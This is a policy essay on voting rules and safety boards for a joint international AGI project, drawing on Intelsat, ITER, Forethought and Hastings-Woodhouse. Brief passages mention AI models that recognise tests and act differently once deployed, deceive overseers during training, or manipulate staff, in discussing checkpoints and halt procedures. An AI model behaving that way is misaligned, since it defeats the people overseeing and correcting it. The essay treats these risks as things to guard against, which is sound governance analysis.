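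Small organisations choose unanimity much more often than large ones. For an organisation that does not deal with security or economics and has no major power among its founders, the statistical model gives a probability of roughly 50% with five founding members, 25% with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that agreement becomes harder to reach as more people have to consent.

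An organisation's subject also affects its voting rule. Dealing with international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being an economic organisation other than a bank or commodity group raises it by 36. Blake and Payton suggest that governments want more control where their core interests, or their leaders' political survival, are at stake. An AGI project with nine members would be small and closely tied to security, so its founders might well ask for vetoes. But major powers tend to push organisations towards weighted voting, and a project that needed American chips and money would probably face that pressure too.

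ITER, the international project building an experimental fusion reactor in France, weights its members' votes by contribution. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the members, which include the US, China, Russia and the European Union, still need unanimity to set the budget, elect the Director-General, admit members or amend the agreement. The overview is a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models. An AGI project might also reserve vetoes for its most important decisions, such as those about scaling, and hire staff or buy computers by majority vote.

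These patterns show which rules governments were willing to accept, but they don't show how well those rules worked. An organisation whose members couldn't agree to act might still have satisfied founders who mainly wanted to avoid being outvoted.

### Delay, lost benefits and hold-up

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that every major voting system has serious defects. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests than to powerful countries or weak international law. In Forethought's summary of their analysis, a stricter rule raises decision costs but lowers "exploitation costs", the losses that a majority can impose on the countries it outvotes. Posner and Sykes predict looser rules in groups whose members are rich and similar,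 because such members have less to fear from each other. The OECD doesn't fit this prediction, since its members are mostly rich but it uses unanimity. It still sets policy fairly quickly because its members largely agree. An AGI project that included both the US and China couldn't count on similar agreement.

There is some evidence that unanimity slows organisations down. Sommerer and colleagues (2021) found that organisations with majority rules tend to have higher policy output, measured by its annual growth, after accounting for other features of their design. Lower output is probably a disadvantage when an organisation is trying to coordinate trade or fight a disease. The finding is harder to interpret for scaling decisions, because a project that approved every training run would have high output and might be extremely dangerous.

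In the nine-member example, at a risk of 0.15%, going ahead is worth 98.5 to Member 5 and waiting is worth 90, so Member 1's veto leaves Member 5 worse off by 8.5. Member 9, which sees no value in waiting, loses the full 98.5. Member 1 expects only 85 from going ahead, because it counts a much larger loss from catastrophe, so its veto leaves it better off by 5. These figures don't prove that the veto is wasteful, since each government chose its own values. The veto protects people whom the other eight have undervalued if Member 1 is right to count future generations so heavily, but if it has exaggerated the loss, people in every member country may wait longer for new medicines for little benefit.

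Unanimity ensures only that the project is at least as cautious as its most cautious member, and that member may not be cautious enough. All nine governments might ignore people outside the project, and then even Member 1's limit could be too high.

A government can also block a step it considers safe. Blake and Payton note that in March 2011 Turkey blocked NATO's operational planning over Libya during a dispute with France. France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside NATO, while Turkey wanted it inside, where it could use its veto to limit French ambitions. In an AGI project, a member might hold up a training run to get more chips or a larger share of the benefits. The others could give it what it wants or threaten to leave, but they might find it hard to tell whether its safety concerns were sincere. Vetoes based on honest mistakes about the risk would add to the delay.

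### Would the project ever proceed?

A joint project can still proceed under unanimity, despite the common-sense objection that one government will always say no and so halt it in practice. In the nine-member example, a step that carries a 1% risk must become ten times safer before Member 1 will approve it, which could take years. Member 1 might also accept more risk if further waiting seemed unlikely to produce better evidence. Its value of waiting might then fall from 90 to 50, which would raise its tolerance from 0.1% to 0.5%.

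The objection is much stronger if a member's tolerance is zero, as it is for a government that values waiting as much as success. If one government in a hundred takes this view, a project with nine members has a 9% chance of including at least one such government, and a project with 190 members has an 85% chance. This would be a serious problem for a design like MAGIC, which is open to every country. Governments that opposed AGI would have a strong reason to join in order to block it, so founders who wanted to build it would have a strong reason to keep them out.

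If alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, is very hard, a halt may be the right result. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and think that neither regulators nor an international body knows how to make superintelligence safe. They doubt that AI systems could solve the problem quickly enough to justify a short pause, because systems capable of the research might themselves be dangerous. On this view, a cautious government that keeps vetoing larger systems protects everyone. If alignment turns out to be easier, its vetoes would delay large benefits for little reason.

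A veto inside one project might not halt AGI development, even if a halt is right, unless a moratorium also bound developers outside the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Governments that want a halt would therefore do better to agree to one openly. MIRI's draft would track AI chips, restrict research and enforce the limits on countries that stayed out. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt include several years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored development project. A deadlocked project would have none of this unless its members had agreed to it separately. It would still have its computers, researchers and latest model, and the pause could end as soon as an election changed one government's position, whether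 or not the next system was any safer.

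## Majority, supermajority and votes weighted by investment

Under majority rule, the member in the middle decides how much risk the project takes. The nine governments in the example have one vote each, so a step needs five votes to pass. At a shared risk estimate of 1%, Members 5 to 9 approve and the step passes, but at 1.1% Member 5 votes no and it fails. The limit is therefore 1%, the median of the nine tolerances. This is a simple case of the median voter theorem.

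A government far from the middle can't move the limit by becoming more extreme. If Member 1's tolerance fell to zero, or Member 9's rose to 50%, the limit would stay at 1%. A government that opposed AGI could halt the project alone under unanimity, but under majority rule it would need four allies. The drawback is that votes don't reflect how much each member stands to lose. At a 1% risk, Member 5 does equally well whether the project goes ahead or waits, yet its vote completes the majority for going ahead. Member 1, which counts a much larger loss from catastrophe, ends up worse off by 90, on a scale where full success is worth 100.

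Majority rule also makes the default much less important. Whether five votes are needed to start a run or to stop it, the run goes ahead if the risk is 1% or lower and doesn't if the risk is higher. A written limit would also end up at 1%, because a majority would prefer to move any other number towards it. This result depends on having an odd number of members, all of whom vote.

Requiring six votes out of nine lowers the limit to 0.8%, because Member 4 must now agree. In general, if a step needs *k* votes, the limit is the *k*th highest tolerance, so seven votes would give 0.5% and eight would give 0.2%. A supermajority brings back the problem of the default, though less severely than unanimity does. If stopping a run also took six votes, the run would continue until the risk exceeded 2%, and the default would decide every case between 0.8% and 2%.

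New members can raise the project's risk limit under majority rule but not under unanimity. If two governments that each tolerate a 4% risk joined the nine, a majority would be six of eleven and the limit would rise from 1% to 2%.

### When one member holds most of the votes

Now suppose votes are weighted by investment. Member 8, which tolerates a 5% risk, has paid for most of the project and holds 52% of the votes, while the other eight members hold 6% each. Under simple majority, Member 8 can approve a step alone and the others can't approve one without it, so the limit is 5%.

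If a step needs two thirds of the votes, Member 8 must find three partners, which brings its side to 70%. The easiest to persuade are Members 9, 7 and 6. Member 6 is the most cautious of these and tolerates a risk of 2%, so that is the limit. If six of the nine members must also approve, Member 4's approval is needed again and the limit falls to 0.8%.

The table also shows what happens if cautious Member 2 holds the 52% instead.

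| Needed to go ahead | Equal votes | Member 8 holds 52% | Member 2 holds 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Two thirds of votes | 0.8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine members | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Every member | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If votes are weighted by investment, the project will therefore accept as much risk as its largest investor is willing to accept, at least under simple majority. Selling votes along with a share of the profits gives the most votes to the governments with the most to gain, which is some reason to expect the project to accept a high level of risk.

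### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

Few designs for a joint AGI project include a voting rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) does, and it includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to check.

Forethought's proposed project would have nine founders: the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries with essential roles in the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join, and presumes that the US wouldn't accept China as a founder. Companies and other countries could join later by buying equity.

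Votes would be proportional to equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models. Half of that would be split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to non-founding members. Companies could buy some of it but couldn't vote.

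Most decisions would need a simple majority. Everyone else together would hold 48% of the votes, so the US could make these decisions alone and couldn't be outvoted on any decision. According to Forethought's summary of the proposal, major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and agreement from two thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision. The four chip countries could do so together, and the Five Eyes couldn't pass a major decision without at least one of them.

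The draft treaty omits the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but in the nine-member example the same omission raised the limit from 0.8% to 2%. It also changes who can block a decision. If all equity counts, the US needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds, and the other founders' 15 points are just enough. Countries outside the founding group could never stop a decision that all nine founders supported, because even if they bought the whole 23%, received the whole 10% and voted together, their 33% would fall just short of the third they need.

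### Training runs are not on the list

Both the summary and the draft treaty count deployment as a major decision, but neither mentions starting a larger training run. The draft's list includes choosing the company that builds the system, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and limiting the goals developers give the system. Any decision not on the list needs only a simple majority, so the US could approve a training run by itself.

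Training runs would have to comply with a responsible scaling policy, a document that sets out which precautions a developer must take as its models become more capable. The members would adopt this policy by a supermajority of votes, and a strict one could restrain the US considerably. However, Forethought doesn't specify whether training would wait if no policy won enough support, or who would judge whether a run complied. If that judgment is an ordinary decision, the US could make it alone. If it counts as enforcing the project's agreements, it would need two thirds of the votes, and the US could veto a finding against itself.

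The draft has a similar gap for training outside the project. Members would need the project's approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that the new model couldn't automate much AI research. Approving these runs isn't on the list either, so the US could presumably approve one by an American company without any other country's support.

This omission is serious because a model can do harm before deployment. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down later. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so members might not get a vote on using a new model for research inside the project.

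With Member 8 in the place of the US, the full proposal would allow a training run with a 5% risk of catastrophe but refuse to deploy a model with a risk above 0.8%. Even if training is usually safer than deployment, that doesn't justify accepting a higher chance of the same catastrophe. Safer training runs would get lower risk estimates, so more of them would be approved under the same limit. Putting training runs above a certain size on the list of major decisions would solve most of the problem.

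### Whose equity counts?

The two-thirds test also depends on whether the total includes companies' equity, which they could own but not vote. Forethought leaves this open.

If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' equity counted, the total would shrink to 77 points and the US would hold 52/77, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone. The same would be true before the project had sold any of the 23%, if unsold equity didn't count.

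Forethought also leaves it unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It describes votes as proportional to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. The board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If none of the 10% carried votes either, the US share of votes would be higher still.

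| Equity that counts towards the total | Total | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% |
| Countries' equity, after companies buy the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% |

In the second and third cases, only the founders' test would stop the US from deploying a model alone, and the draft treaty doesn't contain that test. Non-founding countries could bring the US below two thirds by buying equity. They would need to buy more than one of the 23 percentage points if the 10% carried votes, and more than 11 if it didn't. A simpler solution is to define a supermajority as two thirds of all equity, whether or not its owner can vote.

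### What the proposal gets in return

Forethought has good reasons for giving the US so much power. The US leads in AI, and without a joint project it would most likely develop AGI without giving other governments a vote. A proposal that the US would reject can't restrain it. A say over deployment may be well worth having for Canada or the Netherlands, even without one over training. Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

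Comparable countries have accepted small voting shares before. According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, the UK has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands about 1%. It is much less certain that they would accept such small shares in a project that might lead to superintelligence, because that project, unlike a bank, could threaten their survival.

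The other argument is that a government that can decide alone can decide quickly, whether to start or to stop. If tests during a run suggested that a model was deceiving its overseers, the US could halt the run with its 52%, even if all the others wanted to continue. Under a rule that required six of nine founders to stop a run, four founders voting against could keep it going.

The project could also make the US more cautious. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that raced ahead would lose access to AI-related trade. If this worked, the US would have less to fear from waiting. In the tolerance formula, raising Member 8's value of waiting from 50 to 80 cuts its tolerance from 5% to 2%. For training runs, this effect would improve safety more than the other members' votes, which couldn't stop a run. But the effect depends on China joining or agreeing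 to stop, and Forethought lists China's likely absence among the disadvantages compared with a project led by the United Nations.

The voting rules make more sense given another of Forethought's aims, to prevent any one country from using superintelligence to dominate the rest. The list of major decisions includes constraints to keep the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. The founders would also get kill switches for the data centres and, if technically feasible, separate parts of the encrypted model weights. These protections mainly address who controls a finished system. The proposal relies heavily on American judgment to handle the risk that a system escapes everyone's control during training.

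### How the original Intelsat voted

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave the US an even larger share of the votes. Each participant's share of the votes matched its share of the costs. Comsat, an American company, held 61%, the UK 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Yet the founding treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), restricted the US on decisions that resemble training runs more than deployment.

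The members were to seek unanimity first and otherwise decide by majority. For fourteen kinds of decision, however, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the US, by at least 12.5 percentage points. The other members had only 39% of the votes between them, so in practice these decisions needed the US and other members holding at least 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the US always needed at least one European country.

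The fourteen Intelsat decisions that needed allied support included the type of satellite, the main budgets, contracts above $500,000 and launches. An AGI project that copied this rule would need allied support for the computers and the training runs, as well as for using the result. The original Intelsat was stricter on this point than the AGI proposal named after it.

If the members couldn't agree within sixty days on the satellite type, budgets, contracts or launches needed for the first global system, the extra votes the US needed also fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. The US could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that this kept the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently, while the US still needed some allies.

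In the nine-member example, with Member 8 holding 52%, the same rule would set the limit at 2% for sixty days and then raise it to 3%, because Member 8 would then need only two partners instead of three. This would be a bad rule for scaling decisions. With satellites, delay meant losing money and prestige, and a failed launch meant losing a satellite, so it was reasonable to make delay harder as time passed. But an AI system does not become safer after sixty days of disagreement, and if anything, a dispute that long suggests that the evidence is weak.

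Forethought notes that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. There is therefore little evidence of how well its voting rule worked when members openly disagreed. They may have agreed on most decisions, or the smaller members may have seen no point in opposing something the US could pass anyway.

The US gave up its dominance fairly soon. It had promised to renegotiate in exchange for control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its votes at 40%. According to Forethought, an important decision by the new board needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three board members. The US could no longer make a decision alone or block one alone, since the other members could use the second route to pass it without US support.

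The AGI proposal would follow the same path, with permanent arrangements due in 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. Allies gained influence over the satellite system while it still had decades of use ahead, but in an AGI project they might gain it only after the US had made the most dangerous decisions.

### ITER pays by one formula and votes by another

ITER, the fusion project in France, shows that a large contributor need not control a joint project. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires the seven members to try to reach consensus on any matter that doesn't need unanimity, and they use their weighted votes only if they can't reach it.

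The weights are less lopsided than the contributions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the planned system. During construction, Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, would have three votes and each of the other six members one, and a decision would need six of the nine. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction costs and the others 9.1% each, according to ITER, so Europe would get a third of the votes for almost half of the money. (Forethought's overview gives the cost shares as vote shares.)

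Euratom would need three partners to pass anything, and the other six members could outvote it if they all agreed. Once the reactor was running, Euratom would have six votes, Japan and the US three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision would need 11 of these 20 votes and the support of at least four members. Euratom, Japan and the US would have 12 votes between them but would still need a fourth member.

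The US would find such terms hard to accept for AGI. No member dominates fusion research as the US dominates AI, and Europe had a reason to pay extra because it had competed with Japan to host the reactor. Still, ITER's rule is a useful precedent for smaller founders who want to argue that funding half of a project need not give a member control of it.

ITER also limits its members' control over safety. The project must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation and licensing, and any council decision on these subjects needs Euratom's agreement. So the other members can't relax safety rules over the objections of Euratom, the member whose residents live near the reactor.

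*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a similar division for companies with shareholders around the world. Shareholders would vote on how to run the company, while the host government would set safety standards and could block a dangerous product or shut down development. With a fusion reactor, this division gives control over safety to the government of the people most exposed to an accident. But a loss of control over AGI would endanger people in Nigeria as much as people living next to a data centre in Virginia, and the host government would protect those abroad only if it chose to.

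### Votes do not follow exposure to risk

Neither the median member's risk tolerance nor an investor's share necessarily reflects the harm a catastrophe would do outside the project. The median depends only on the members' own tolerances, so it won't reflect that harm if most members ignore it.

Suppose that for every person inside the nine member states there are seven outside, equally exposed to a catastrophe, and that the members have counted only their own losses. Member 5's loss of 900 should then be 7,200. If the benefits still went only to the members, its tolerance would fall from 1% to 10/7,300, or about 0.14%. Correcting the other members' losses in the same way would not change how the members rank by tolerance, so the project's limit under majority rule would also fall to 0.14%. The original limit would be about seven times too high, even though every government had voted honestly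 and followed the rule. If outsiders shared equally in the benefits, Member 5's gains and losses would all rise eightfold, and the 1% limit would be correct.

A supermajority usually makes the project more cautious, but only within the range of its members' tolerances. In this example, if all nine members counted only their own losses, requiring six votes would set the accepted risk at 0.8%, still far above the 0.11% that the same rule would give after the correction.

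The case for the median is stronger if governments are all trying to answer the same question. If each made an honest estimate of the risk justified for everyone exposed, and their errors were independent, the middle estimate would probably be more accurate than most of the others. But governments differ partly because their interests differ, so the median of nine governments' answers is partly a compromise among those nine countries that leaves out the rest of the world.

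Investment is a worse guide to exposure than membership, because poor countries can buy few votes even though their people's lives are equally at risk. The US has about 4.2% of the world's population, by Bostrom's figures, and would hold 52% of the equity in Intelsat for AGI. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9% from the share set aside for countries in good standing, and might not be able to vote that equity.

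Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under his model, but he compares it with realistic alternatives such as a purely American government project, in which 95.8% of humanity would have no ownership or formal influence. Wide shareholding and Intelsat for AGI are both improvements on that, but they would not necessarily set a low enough limit on risk. A Nigerian with a tiny indirect stake in the project would still be exposed to whatever risk the largest shareholder accepts.

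A project could separate votes from money more fully. Bostrom's model allows for shares that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and for many decisions the EU requires support from states representing a set share of its population. An AGI project might likewise require a majority among countries that had invested nothing. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a similar rule. Its council needs a majority in each of four groups of countries to make important decisions, and one of those groups is made up of developing states. The US wanted weighted voting instead and refused to join.

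## A technical safety board

Governments could leave scaling decisions to a technical safety board, a group of appointed experts with authority to approve or refuse each step. Experts would probably understand the evidence better than ministers and might care less about national advantage. Their expertise would help them judge how dangerous a step is, but governments also disagree about how much danger to accept. The board could settle that disagreement only by choosing the limit itself, and technical expertise doesn't qualify its members to make that choice for everyone else.

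### A design for an American project

The most detailed plan for such a board is for a purely American project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken control of AGI development and asks how it could reduce the risks.

For each decision, a risk monitoring team that has no part in building the model would first estimate the probability of each serious harm that could follow from moving to the next stage, such as loss of control or misuse. It would also estimate the total risk of catastrophe and forecast the risk several stages ahead. The researchers would then submit a safety case to the board, including an emergency plan, and could go ahead only if a supermajority approved.

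Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints for each model:

1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data;
2. after pre-training, before the researchers refine the model's behaviour and add safeguards;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

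Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, the US could apparently approve a training run alone. A vote before pre-training would prevent that. None of the four votes covers public release, so a project that planned to sell access would need to add one. Repeated votes are useful because some models can tell a test from real use, so a dangerous model might behave well in tests and act differently once it had more freedom.

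Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague to stop it. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the project's auditors and the risk team, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt training only briefly, because extending a pause would require approval from increasingly senior people.

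That last condition leaves the default unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse also lists resuming training among the decisions that should need a supermajority. Suppose a supermajority is four of five board members, and three want to resume while two want to keep waiting. The run stays paused if resuming takes four votes, but restarts if extending the pause does. The project should state that a paused run stays paused until the board accepts a new safety case, which seems to be the intention. One worried engineer could then stop a run that six of the nine governments in the earlier example wanted to continue, and restarting it would take a supermajority of experts.

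### The nuclear regulators behind the design

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from two American bodies. One, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, oversees the sites where the Department of Energy handles nuclear weapons. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The Department must give the board access to its sites and respond to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

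The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, can make binding rules and refuse licences. It has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 staff to oversee 54 power plants. The president and Senate appoint the commissioners in much the same way, but the law that created the Commission doesn't require them to have particular expertise. The proposed AGI board would have expert members, like the weapons board, and binding authority, like the Commission, though Congress would have to grant it that authority.

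Finding experts would be harder than in nuclear safety because nobody agrees on who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who had were more worried. Surveys also find that researchers who publish on machine learning in general give lower risk estimates than safety specialists do. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose people who have studied the dangers, which seems right for a body that must assess them. But people may study a danger because it already worries them, so a rule about qualifications could push the board's risk estimates up or down before it looked at any evidence.

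### If nine governments appoint the board

An international project has no president or senate to choose its experts. Each of the nine governments could fill one seat, but it might pick someone who shares its views and replace anyone who stopped sharing them. If all nine experts had the same risk tolerances as their governments and agreed on the risk, the board would set the same limits as the governments would by voting themselves.

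The governments could instead choose every member jointly, but they would need a voting rule for appointments. If Intelsat for AGI added a safety board and treated appointments as ordinary decisions, the US, with 52% of the votes, could fill every seat. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent this but let any government keep seats empty. If a five-member board needed four approvals, two vacancies would leave it unable to approve anything, which a government that opposed AGI might welcome. Letting members stay in office until their successors arrive would remove much of the incentive to block appointments.

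The founders could also adapt the American limit on members from one party by capping the seats held by each country's citizens. Long terms without reappointment would help too, since an expert seeking reappointment has a reason to please the government that can grant it. These rules wouldn't remove an expert's national loyalty, but they would reduce the personal consequences of an unpopular vote.

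Secret evidence is a harder problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. In a multinational project, the host government would probably control security clearances, so it could exclude an expert it disliked without formally rejecting them. A Dutch member might see worrying test results and be forbidden to describe them to the Dutch government, which would have to trust the board's verdict.

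A recent dispute between Anthropic and a British parliamentary committee shows how this could happen. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, extensive access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. When the committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

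A government that had paid for a share of a joint project would have a stronger claim to the evidence than a foreign parliament has to a private company's. But the host would have the same reason as a company to refuse, because each additional reader could leak it. METR was at least able to publish a list of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A safety board could give a similar list to governments without full access, so they would know how much of its verdict they were taking on trust.

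### Estimating the risk or choosing the limit

Governments could have the board estimate the risk of a step and compare it with a limit they had set, or they could let the board choose the limit as well. Hastings-Woodhouse's American board would choose the limit.

If the governments keep control of the limit, they still have to agree on a number. The nine governments in the example would still split six to three over a 0.6% risk if they all believed the board's estimate, because the board would have settled only the question of probability. (Merging several experts' beliefs into one estimate has a theory of its own.)

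Setting the limit first still has some benefit. Governments could argue about it once, before they knew which training runs it would block, instead of at every checkpoint. A government that wanted to approve a particular run would then have to argue openly for a higher limit or challenge the board's estimate.

If the board also chooses the limit, governments no longer vote on how much risk to accept, so their disagreement can't hold up a decision. Member 1 gives up its right to insist on 0.1%, and Member 9 gives up its right to argue for 10%. Governments would probably argue over appointments to the board instead, since five cautious experts would choose a lower limit than five bold ones.

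Choosing a limit depends partly on values, so it isn't a technical decision. Two experts who agree on the meaning of every test result could still choose limits of 0.1% and 1%, without either making a scientific mistake, because one gives more weight to people who don't exist yet.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to politicians, but admits that worries about competitors could affect the board's tolerance for risk. According to the tolerance formula, they should. A board that ignored rivals completely would in effect be assuming that rivals make waiting no worse, so it needs some view of strategy to choose a risk limit.

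The risk monitoring team is easier to keep separate. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 US National Research Council report that distinguished assessing a risk, which means describing it as accurately as possible, from managing it, which involves value judgements. The Council feared that fully separate staffs would communicate less, so it didn't recommend them. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them, because geopolitical pressure could distort the estimates, but would have them meet weekly. In the European Union, experts similarly assess food hazards and politicians decide what to allow.

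For an international project, it seems better for governments to set the limit publicly and for the board to estimate the risk. The public could then see who had chosen the limit and object to it. But nine governments might choose a limit that suits only their own citizens. They could instead instruct the board to approve a step only when its risk is justified for everyone exposed. That would protect outsiders better, but the board would have to decide for itself how to weigh a Nigerian's life against a faster cure in Canada, or a person alive now against one born in 2150.

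### Can governments overrule the board?

The strength of the board's limit depends on the rule for overruling it. Suppose the board sets the limit at 0.3%, and the board and all nine governments agree about the risk of each step. The project would then accept the following levels of risk.

| Governments' power over the board | Highest risk the project accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Five of nine can overrule a refusal | 1% |
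| Six of nine can overrule a refusal | 0.8% |
| All nine together can overrule a refusal | 0.3% |
| Five of nine can block an approval | 0.3% |
| Any one can block an approval | 0.1% |

If five governments can overrule a refusal, the board's lower limit makes no difference and the project is back to majority rule. A power to block approvals doesn't have this problem, because it can only make the project more cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the American president similar authority to immediately halt any training run. An international project could let governments stop a step the board had approved, but require all of them to agree to allow one it had refused.

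Governments could also change the rules. Congress could withdraw the American board's authority by passing another law. A treaty that required every member's consent to amendments would protect an international board better, although a government could still leave the project or stop paying for it.

### Can experts estimate the risk today?

A board needs a risk estimate accurate enough to compare with its limit, but experts can't yet reliably produce one for the most capable systems. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there are no established methods for forecasting AI catastrophes, and that full safety cases aren't yet possible for models much more advanced than today's.

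The public documents closest to a safety case are reports in which developers argue that their own models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow, or that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A board with a limit of 0.1% would have to convert phrases like "somewhat unlikely" into numbers.

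Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so a board with access to the company's staff and computers might have learned more.

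This kind of reassurance would do little to help a board decide whether to build a more capable system. A model's weakness may be good evidence that it can't cause a catastrophe, but that evidence doesn't apply to a stronger model. The board would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument in which Jurkovic and colleagues had less confidence.

Other evidence arrives too late. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, but METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without serious incident. A board voting before internal use wouldn't have that experience. A developer's evidence can also be thin. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks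 from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this conclusion inadequately supported, since it rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Reviewers and developers can also agree about how dangerous a model is but disagree about whether it has crossed a written limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In a joint project, the outcome of such a disagreement could determine whether a training run had to stop.

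### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and reported their confidence. The study then checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair.

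Before the discussions, the researchers' judgements matched 53% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%, so discussion by itself didn't help, but agreement reached 68% among judgements held with strong confidence. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence. If a safety board resembled this group and acted only when its members felt sure, it would refuse most requests.

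For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preference 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the risk team might use the project's own models to forecast danger, with the board's permission, but this result gives the team little reason to rely on the models' judgement yet.

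These figures don't measure how often a safety board would make a mistake. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, and in the first round they had about six minutes for each proposal, while a board could spend weeks on a safety case. A board would also be estimating a danger rather than choosing the better of two research ideas. The study is mostly a reason not to assume that qualified people who read the same document will reach the same conclusion.

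Requiring a supermajority offers some protection against approving dangerous systems if experts make independent mistakes. Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system. A board that needs three votes would approve it 16% of the time, and one that needs four would approve it 3% of the time. The stricter rule also blocks more safe systems. If each expert has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, the board would reject it 16% of the time under the three-vote rule and 47% under the four-vote rule.

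But the members' mistakes might not be independent. If all five trusted the same misleading test, the board would be no more reliable than one expert, whatever majority it required. The pool of candidates is also small and closely connected. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR as a possible source of board members. METR works from the research centre Constellation, which also hosts some staff of AI companies, and the TASTE study recruited some of its researchers there.

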